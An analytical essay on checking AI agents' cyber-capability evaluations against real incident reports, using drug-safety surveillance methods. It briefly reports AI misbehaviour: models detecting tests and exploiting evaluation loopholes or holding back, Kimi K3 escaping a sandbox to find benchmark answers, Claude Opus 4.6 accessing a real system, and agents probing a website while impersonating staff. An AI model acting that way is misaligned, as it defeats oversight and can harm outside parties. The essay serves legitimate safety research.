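# Checking dangerous capability evaluations of AI agents against field incident reports

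## Why field reports are compared with laboratory tests

Companies that build AI models, and some government bodies, test those models for abilities that could cause serious harm if misused. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations, and many of them concern cyberattacks. Several of the same companies also publish accounts of real attackers who used their models. Each kind of evidence should help check the other. If testers find that a model can take over a company's network, similar takeovers may begin to appear in the accounts. The test missed something if attackers use the model to do what testers thought it could not. Since the 1960s, medicine has similarly compared trials of a drug before approval with reports of harm from people who take it afterwards.

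### The test and the report

AI agents are AI models that act through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. To test an agent, evaluators put it in a simulated network, give it a goal and score how far it gets. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute in April 2026, describes one such test. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, built a mock company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

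This network had no defenders, the agent already had access when it started, and actions that would normally set off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The tests have since become harder. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved a better-protected range in every completed run, though with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that again no security team was watching.

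Developers tie decisions to results like these. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A cyber range is a simulation, so someone has to argue that results from it would hold for real systems. Evidence from outside the laboratory could help support that argument.

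A field incident is an actual or attempted cyberattack, outside a test, in which an attacker used an AI system or an AI agent acted without a human attacker. A field report is a written account of one or more such incidents. Many of the most detailed reports come from AI companies, which can examine activity on their customers' accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. Other sources compile incidents from the press. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents of all kinds in October 2025, drawn from 5,300 reports, according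 to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Comparing field reports with earlier tests is what *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls post-deployment assessment, which means checking real-world outcomes against the risk analysis done before release. The need for it is growing because the tests have become less dependable in one respect. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

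### What drug trials miss

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines after approval. It exists because trials are too small, too short and too selective to find every harm. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) covers the 200 new medicines that the European Union approved centrally between 2000 and 2010. A median of 1,708 people had taken each standard medicine before approval. If a drug causes a reaction in one patient in 5,000, the chance that none of 1,708 people has it is (4,999/5,000)^1,708, or about 71 per cent. Proving a link is even harder when the event also occurs without the drug. If a drug doubles the risk of an event that otherwise affects one person in 5,000, a trial needs 117,697 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

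Trials also provide little data on long-term use. For medicines that patients may take for decades, the international guideline asks for only 100 people with a full year of use. Trials usually leave out pregnant women, children and the elderly, as *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)* explains, and they test the drug under ideal conditions, without the forgotten doses, errors and misuse that occur in ordinary life.

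Doctors' reports drew attention to the harm caused by thalidomide after the drug was already on sale. It went on the market in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and spread to more than 50 countries. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* puts the number of affected infants at about 12,000. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian doctor, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations occurred in as many as 20 per cent of births to women who had taken thalidomide in pregnancy, compared with 1.5 per cent of births in general. Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion in Germany at about the same time. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) describes the organised reporting that followed. Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a form for reporting suspected reactions, in 1964, and the World Health Organization began an international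 programme with ten member countries in 1968.

A Yellow Card is a spontaneous report, sent in by someone who noticed an event rather than collected as part of a study. A cluster of such reports may amount to a signal, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not establish a cause. Unlike most signals, McBride's letter included a rate among the exposed that could be compared with the ordinary rate. He delivered babies, so he had some idea of the total number of births needed to work out a rate.

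Drug-safety specialists have developed several ways of working with reports that lack this, and four of them matter for AI:

- Causality assessment is a structured judgement of how likely it is that the suspected product caused the reported event. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, write from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it still rests mainly on expert judgement.
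- Under-reporting estimates put a figure on the share of real incidents that never enter the record. In Britain perhaps 10 per cent of serious drug reactions reach the regulator, and 2 to 4 per cent of the rest, according to *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*.
- Stimulated reporting means extra reports that come from publicity, warnings or new duties and not from extra incidents. *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* puts part of the long rise in Yellow Card reports down to greater awareness.
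- Disproportionality analysis compares how often people report an event with one product and with all the others in the same database, which gives analysts something to work with when they do not know how many people took the drug.

### Where the comparison with medicine holds

Other researchers have already proposed borrowing methods from the health field. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. Abraham and colleagues took their methods from disease surveillance.

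The most obvious similarity between drug trials and cyber evaluations is that both take place before release, under conditions that differ from those after it. But a drug trial with selected patients and close supervision mostly errs by missing harm, while a cyber evaluation can overstate or understate the danger. A test network without defenders makes an agent look more dangerous than it would be against a guarded target. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its limits on computing effort and its simple supporting software cause one of its test suites to understate what models can do. A disagreement between field reports and test results therefore does not by itself show which way the test was wrong.

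Field reports are also selective, as drug reports are. Anthropic writes that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify what the users had done, which excludes attackers who left little trace.

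Then there is the missing denominator. Abraham and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities: how much people use the systems, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. As a simple product,

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × probability of a report.

If reports double in a year, any one of the three terms may have doubled while the other two stayed the same. Only the middle term describes how dangerous a given amount of use is. For self-driving cars in California, Abraham and colleagues could divide by miles driven because the state collects that figure. Nobody outside the AI companies has an equivalent figure for cyber-capable agents, and the right unit is unclear. Accounts, hours of agent activity and attempted intrusions would each give a different rate.

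### Where it fails

Patients with a bad drug reaction generally want someone to notice, whereas attackers want to avoid notice and learn how to do so. Anthropic describes persistent groups that continuously test its safeguards and try to evade detection. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see how it is then used. Evasion therefore affects which incidents go unreported, and perhaps how many. The British figures suggest that minor drug reactions go unreported more often than serious ones. With cyberattacks, the most capable offenders may be the most likely to be missing from the reports, and a correction factor borrowed from medicine would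 then adjust for the opposite pattern.

Unlike a medicine, an AI model can also change from one year to the next while keeping its name. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. A field report that gives only a model's name may therefore describe a different version from the one evaluated. Often it describes a different model altogether. The cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they cannot confirm or contradict the Mythos result from April. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models, which carry stronger safeguards.

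A dose is harder to define for an AI agent than for a tablet, which contains a stated number of milligrams, because an agent's effect depends on who is running it and on its scaffolding, the surrounding code and tools that let a model chain many actions together. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk actor in their data, behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. That actor differed from the others by having software that let the model run the stages of an attack by itself. Two reports can therefore name the same model and techniques but describe very different exposures.

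The last difference is who holds the evidence. Most drug reports reach the FDA through industry, which Ball and Dal Pan say sends nearly two million a year, compared with several hundred thousand that come directly from the public. But a drug report begins with a patient or doctor who saw the reaction, usually knows which drug was involved, and can go to the regulator without asking the manufacturer. The victim of a cyberattack sees the intrusion, but whether an AI agent was behind it, and which one, may be visible only in provider telemetry, the records an AI company holds of how accounts used its models. The company decides what to publish from those records, and it has a commercial interest in how its product and its vigilance appear.

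### Capability, uplift and frequency

A field report may provide evidence about capability, uplift or frequency, which are often confused. Capability is whether an AI system can do a dangerous task at all. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. Frequency is how often AI systems do the task in practice.

In one case from Anthropic's September report, an intruder working with Claude went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If the account is accurate, this is fairly direct evidence of what a person can do with Claude against a real target. It doesn't show that the model could have done it alone, which is what a cyber range measures, so a reader needs to know how much the person contributed.

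Measuring uplift requires a comparison that the case does not supply. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The break-in took three hours, but nobody observed the same intruder attempting it without Claude, and a skilled intruder might have needed four hours or forty. A range score doesn't measure uplift either, because the agent there works without a human attacker whose results could improve.

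A single case chosen for its novelty is almost no evidence of how often such cases occur, and larger numbers of cases help only to a limited extent. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts in their study at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They interpret this as a real shift towards riskier use, and they may be right, since more of the later users asked for help inside networks they had already entered. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Either way, the figure is a share of selected accounts, so it would not change if the number of attackers doubled and the mix stayed the same.

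Field reports can refute some laboratory findings more easily than others. If a laboratory concludes that a model cannot carry out some attack on its own, one well-documented case of the model doing so is enough to overturn that conclusion. If the laboratory instead concludes that the model can, it may still be right after a year without reports, because attackers may have lacked access, preferred cheaper methods or gone unnoticed. Abraham and colleagues likewise treat kinds of incident with no recorded cases as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". A lack of reports would count against the evaluation only if someone had first worked out how many reports to expect if its result were correct.

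## Turning an evaluation result into a prediction about the field

Before reading any field reports, an analyst writes down what the evaluation result implies about real attacks and what observations would count against that prediction. Otherwise, the analyst could reconcile almost any reports with the result, taking a serious attack as evidence that the evaluators were right to worry and a year without one as evidence that the safeguards worked.

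A prediction that incident reports can contradict must specify the model version, attacker, target and period, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Some companies already specify some of these details in the thresholds at which they promise stronger precautions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds in companies' published safety frameworks. Magic, a developer of coding models, has one that is close to a prediction. It is met when a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon's threshold concerns how much a model helps a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws. One of OpenAI's "Critical" criteria requires the model itself to devise and carry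 out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. A report of a criminal who steered an agent through every step of a break-in would therefore be relevant to Amazon's threshold but nearly useless for checking OpenAI's.

None of the three gives a date by which attacks should appear once a model crosses the threshold. Jackson and colleagues object more generally that many thresholds rely on capability benchmarks alone and are only weakly connected to empirical evidence.

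### Four kinds of cyber test

The oldest of the common tests is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the solver breaks into a small program or machine to retrieve a hidden string of text. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a set of these puzzles called Cybench to compare models from 2025. GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent. A high score shows that a model has some of the skills an intruder needs, but not that it can choose a target, move between machines or avoid notice, because each puzzle has a known solution and usually involves a single machine.

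Exploit-writing benchmarks test one of those skills in more depth. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets with each, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and never reached the last stage. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Their average score was 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The model receives each flaw at the start, so the benchmark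 doesn't test whether it can find one. It also doesn't test whether the model can get the exploit to a victim.

Simulated company networks, or cyber ranges, resemble a whole attack more closely than other evaluations do. The AI Security Institute published the newest scores on 1 December 2026, for Zero Energy, its hardest range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The institute did not plant a route through the network, though it had done so in The Last Ones. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, and that the median cost of a solution was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

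The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems, real users or internet access. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting in. The small number of attempts also leaves the success rate uncertain, because a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still succeed twelve times in a row in about one in twenty such tests.

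The fourth kind of test gives the same task to people with and without AI, and the difference between their results is a direct estimate of uplift. Such studies are expensive, and volunteers working for a few hours may behave very differently from criminals with months to spend. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, approximated the comparison without human participants. They put sequences of twelve prompts about romance scams, impersonation of executives and identity theft to 14 models, and had an AI grader compare the answers with an expert-based estimate of what a web search would provide. In 67.5 per cent of cases the model refused or did no better than that estimate. Because the prompts were fixed, the study leaves out criminals who try again after a disappointing answer. It also measured how much the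 models' information would help with fraud, which is a poor guide to what an agent can do inside a network.

### Why scores run too high or too low

Most of the features that make a test manageable also make it easier than a real attack. Evaluators supply the flaw or the first foothold, and nobody is defending the network. A model can also score well by exploiting loopholes of the kind Bengio and colleagues warn about. In August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in, and looked for a benchmark's answers online. Escaping from a sandbox is also a cyber skill, but a score obtained that way does not measure the skill the benchmark was meant to test.

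Other features push scores down. The most important is weak elicitation, where evaluators fail to get the best performance the model is capable of. This may partly explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, since the AI Security Institute notes that more time, more computing or different prompts might have changed the result. Bengio and colleagues say the problem is likely to persist because improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. An attacker can add computing power, and often better scaffolding, long after the evaluator has published a score. Partly for this reason, the institute calls its Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that recognises a test and holds back would also score lower.

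Attackers can also try more often than evaluators do. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models in the same assessment completed it in six and seven out of ten. If one in ten were Kimi K3's true success rate against similar real networks, someone who used it to attack 20 of them would have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting through at least one. However, a failed attempt on a real network may alert somebody, and ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

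Low scores also go out of date quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of long attack scenarios, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* by the security company Irregular. In 2026, Irregular tested Kimi K3, an openly available model, and found that it could keep track of a long attack and recover from failed approaches. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* described leading systems as struggling to recover from basic errors in longer tasks, but the Astra models have since solved a cyber range that requires this kind of recovery.

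It is better to narrow the prediction to targets that resemble the test than to correct for all this with a general adjustment, because nobody knows whether that adjustment should raise or lower the estimate. For example, The Last Ones is a fairly good model of a small firm with old software, nobody watching the logs and an intruder who already has a password. A prediction about that firm needs far less correction than one about a bank with a security team on duty all night, which the test models poorly.

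### With safeguards and without

The version OpenAI sells to the public has its cyber safeguards switched on, unlike the Astra models that the British institute tested. Thesis9, citing OpenAI's system card of 17 November, reports that the company offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. The card places both GPT-6.2 models at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The Zero Energy scores can therefore help predict what approved users could do if they turned to crime, and what anyone who gets past the safeguards could do, but not how many people will get past them.

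Safeguards can make a large difference. In the fraud study by Mai and colleagues, 5.6 per cent of all responses contained attack material that was ready to use or better. The figure was 22.5 per cent for the two open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. Safeguards hardly matter for Kimi K3, because they did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to.

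Different evidence also refutes the two kinds of claim. Suppose a developer claims both that its model cannot break into a hardened network and that its safeguards would prevent the model from trying. One sound report that an attacker used the public version to break into such a network contradicts both claims. If the attacker used a copy without safeguards, the report contradicts only the first. If the report gives only the model's name, readers may not be able to tell which version was used.

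### What one report can refute

A single sound report can refute the claim that a model cannot do something. The claim that the model rarely does it is harder to refute, because we should expect an occasional report even if the claim is true. A few reports do little to weaken it unless we also know how many attacks people attempted. An absence of reports refutes neither claim. Bengio and colleagues report that harms from AI-assisted scams, fraud and similar crimes are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited, so this evidence does little to test whether such harms are rare.

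Much depends on the word "sound". Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators are 95 per cent sure a model cannot carry out a certain attack. If they are wrong, a report of it doing so will appear half the time. If they are right, a mistaken or exaggerated report will still appear one time in twenty. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model can do it, after one report:

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34.

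The evaluators should be much less confident than they were before the report, but still think they are probably right. If investigators had checked the attacker's records so carefully that a false report would appear only one time in a thousand, the probability that the evaluators were wrong would be 96 per cent. Without any report, that probability would fall from the original 5 per cent to just under 3.

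A real prediction involves more than two uncertain quantities, and Jackson and colleagues propose handling them with Bayesian networks. In these networks, each uncertain quantity is a node, arrows show which nodes depend on which, and every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. One node might be the model's ability to cross a company network alone, another the skill of the person running it, and a third the success of an attack. News of a successful attack raises both the probability that the model has this ability and the probability that the operator is skilled. If investigators then learn that the operator was an expert who chose every step, the probability that the model could have done it alone falls back towards where it started, a correction that a simple count of incidents would not include.

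Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the approach on phishing, breaking the effect of AI into separate variables and recombining them into a risk estimate. For network attacks, many of the probabilities in the tables would have to come from expert judgement, and a precise-looking output could hide how little anyone knows about, for example, attackers' choice of model. The diagram is still useful without good numbers, because an analyst has to list the assumptions that connect a test score to an incident report in order to draw it.

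### A worked example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on 23 October 2026. It promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face now offers them for download. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from that additional training before the release. It did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a company statement quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

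Moonshot measured the removal's effect on its own exploit-writing test, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections switched on. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must exploit the flaw to run code of its own choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

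The flaws in Moonshot's test were already public, so the likely targets in real attacks are systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix. An attacker can often learn from the public warning and the fix roughly what the agent learned from the hint, so the test is more realistic than it first appears. Success also depends on the software being attacked. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which require running the attacker's code, but never did so with any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. A prediction from Moonshot's test should therefore cover only server software of the kind Moonshot used.

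A second prediction can be based on K3's one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the same model and much better at exploits, so it is reasonable to expect it to succeed at least as often, although the joint assessment did not include K3.1 Pro. The third prediction is based on Moonshot's statement, reported by Maier, that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. All three predictions cover the period from 4 November 2026 to 3 November 2027 and concern the released weights, with whatever safeguards the attacker has left in place.

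| Prediction | Actor | Target | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can write working exploits for most newly disclosed flaws of the kind tested | Someone able to run an agent but not to write such exploits | Unpatched servers running open-source software | Attack records in which the model fails on most such flaws, with at least three attempts at each |
| The model, working alone, takes over at least one network in ten | An intruder who already has access and leaves the agent to work | Small company networks with no one monitoring them | No success in 30 recorded attempts, which a one-in-ten rate would produce only 4 per cent of the time |
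| The model makes possible no attack beyond the reach of the older closed models | Anyone, including a state group | Any, including hardened networks | One sound report of such an attack, if the closed models fail to repeat it with safeguards off |

The first two predictions are that the model can do something, so only recorded failures count against them. Those records would be hard to get. Moonshot cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, so the main source would be the attackers' own machines, and Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely specify the model. Agents that fail conspicuously may also be easier to catch, in which case the recovered records would contain too many failures. A single attack could overturn only the third prediction, and someone would still have to rerun that attack with the older models.

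Field reports cannot test the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up, because the company never released the stronger version. The scores also do not show how long the reduction will last, because a group with suitable data and computing power could train some of the missing skill back into the weights.

The scores also can't be used to predict the number of attacks. Moonshot itself reports a score of 85.7 per cent on the same test for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's rival open model, so an attacker choosing by score would have no reason to prefer Kimi. A model's popularity doesn't follow from its abilities either. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage. A year with no reported Kimi attacks might mean only that criminals were using something else.

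## Collecting and defining cases

To test predictions like these, an analyst needs a case series, which is a set of incidents that all meet the same written definition. Drug regulators agreed on an international definition in 2003, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the current version as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). A valid report needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and an adverse event. If one of the four is missing, the company that received the report has to look for it before the report can count as a case. Each element has a counterpart in a cyberattack, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 has all four.

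| Drug report | Cyber incident | The espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable patient | A specific victim or intended target | About 30 organisations, described by sector |
| Identifiable reporter | A source with first-hand evidence | Anthropic, from its own account records |
| Suspect medicine | A suspected AI model or tool | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| Adverse event | A malicious act, successful or not | Attempted break-ins, a few of which succeeded |

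An age or a sex is enough to meet the requirement for a patient, because the aim is to establish that a particular person exists. The same standard suits victims who want to stay anonymous, so "a chemical manufacturer, attacked in September" would be enough. However, EMA does not accept "Twenty patients experienced…" as a case until someone has found details of an individual patient. Similarly, Anthropic's figure of about 30 targets should not be counted as 30 cases. The public accounts describe one operation, so it should be recorded as one case, with a separate field for the number of targets.

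Whoever reports an incident must have first-hand knowledge of it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) treats second-hand reports as incomplete and does not accept a username alone as proof of a real person, a rule that would exclude most boasts on criminal forums. A drug company that learns of a possible reaction from a newspaper must still record and assess it. News stories about cyberattacks should likewise be recorded and assessed, and used as leads to find whoever saw the evidence.

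The suspected AI product is harder to identify in a cyberattack, because victims seldom know what the attacker used. A report should therefore give a reason for suspecting AI, and an impression that the attack was unusually fast should not be enough.

Someone who asks a model for malware and never uses it has prepared for an attack, but no event has occurred yet. Medicine makes an exception for near misses, such as a dispensing error that a pharmacist catches in time. Where regulators require reports of near misses, the report must include every element except the patient. A similar exception would cover the case in *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), an entry in the OECD's news monitor. A criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google stopped the group before it could carry out its planned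 mass attack.

### The fields that matter most

A report with these four elements is a case, but whether it is useful for checking an evaluation depends mainly on six more fields: the model version, the agent's autonomy, the safeguards in force, the operator's skill, the outcome, and how anyone established that AI was involved.

A case record needs to list autonomy and outcome separately for each stage of an attack. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker who directed an agent through the messaging service Telegram. The agent's autonomous attacks failed at authentication barriers, but the hacker stole data through manual attacks. Labeling the whole incident "autonomous" and "data stolen" would wrongly suggest that the autonomous attacks succeeded. The OECD entry's machine-written summary comes close to this mistake because it describes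 the AI-driven attacks as enabling the theft.

The same case shows why incident records need a field for safeguards. Western AI services had refused the hacker's requests for help with attacks. A record that named only DeepSeek would omit these refusals, which are evidence that the other services' safeguards worked, at least against this person.

Claude Code can run on several models, so knowing that the espionage campaign used it is not enough to match the campaign to a particular evaluation. If the source does not give the model version, the dates of the activity can narrow the possibilities.

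Operator skill may be the hardest field to fill in. The number of techniques an attacker used is a poor guide, because the least skilled people in Anthropic's data used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). The attacker's actions without the model's help are probably better evidence, where investigators can recover them.

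The last field records how AI use was established, which limits what the other fields can contain. In the Google case, the evidence included explanatory notes in the code and patterns typical of AI-written programs. Such traces can show that a model probably wrote the exploit, but not which version of the model, or whether a person or an agent would have chosen the targets.

Analysts should enter "unknown" where a source is silent, because someone counting the cases later could easily read a blank under autonomy as "human-run". The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks drug companies to keep the reporter's original words and clearly mark their own evaluations. An analyst recording a cyber incident would likewise quote a phrase such as "largely autonomous" and enter their own rating beside it.

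### Where the reports come from

An AI company's telemetry can fill more of these fields than any other source. Its staff can read what the attacker asked, how the model responded and which commands the agent ran, and they know the model version. But they can't see the attacker's use of other models, and may not learn what happened on the victim's network.

A company can also overlook incidents in records it already holds. *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 accessed a real system, and that Anthropic went on to review 481 million evaluation transcripts. No malicious user was involved, so nobody was trying to hide the incident. Attackers who disguise their requests should be harder to find.

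Security firms work from what attackers leave behind. Ahmed (2026) reports in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. Affiliates carry out attacks with software that a ransomware group supplies. The servers held the AI messages, stolen credentials and 46 builds of the program that encrypts victims' files. A find like this lets investigators compare what attackers asked a model with the tools and stolen data on the same machines, whichever company made the model. But attackers who leave their servers open may be less careful than most, and investigators can't tell from the number of messages how many attacks there were.

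Some malware contains instructions for an AI model and calls the model while it runs. Analysts who obtain a sample can often read those instructions, which leaves little doubt that the malware uses AI, but the sample may not show whether anyone has used the malware. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock, after finding samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the samples were a research prototype from New York University. ESET then updated its report to say that the university's prototype closely resembled the samples, which supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. Case records should allow for such corrections.

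Victims know the most about an incident's outcome but usually the least about the model involved. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the group's site and impersonated staff. Unlike most victims, who have nobody to ask, Epoch AI could connect the events to an evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Police and intelligence agencies can sometimes seize an attacker's machine or demand a company's records, but they may have reasons to keep what they find secret.

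News-based databases cover the widest range of sources but add the least evidence of their own. The OECD monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models classify AI-related events as incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could), or neither. The majority of articles about an event determines its label. If two of three articles about an attack seem to describe a hazard, the attack is labeled a hazard, even if the third contains evidence of harm. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

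A tracker at MIT uses a language model to label the reports in the AI Incident Database. The labels add no new facts and can mislead. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263*, the entry on the espionage campaign, a machine-assigned category is "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Someone searching by category for network break-ins might miss it. Such databases are useful for finding cases, but the fields for each case should come from the original source wherever it is available.

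### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues shows how much a company can learn from its own telemetry. It draws on accounts that Anthropic identified through automated safeguards and staff investigations, and banned between March 2025 and March 2026. For each of the 832 accounts with enough detail, the researchers wrote a summary, identified the attack techniques in it and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are broad aims such as gaining access or stealing data.

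This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques. The observations average 16.7 per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each observation is apparently one technique noted for one account, not a separate attack.

Most of the activity was preparation. Guru and colleagues found that 574 of the 832 accounts, or 69 per cent, used Claude to develop attack capabilities, ranging from code that injects itself into other programs to scripts for managing large numbers of accounts. Of these, 560 accounts, or 67.3 per cent of the total, developed malware. Nearly 65 per cent of all accounts sought help with disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used the model for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network. An agent has to do this to complete a cyber range such as The Last Ones, so most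 of the accounts show no sign of the activity that a cyber range tests.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent, as measured by a score that Anthropic designed. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The researchers added these components because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was absent. Someone who built working malware with Claude can therefore score well above zero without any known victim. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate first, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise is not evidence that more attacks succeeded.

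The changes in individual techniques are easier to interpret. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9 per cent, while those of phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. Both changes fit the researchers' view that users were asking for more help with what they did after breaking in.

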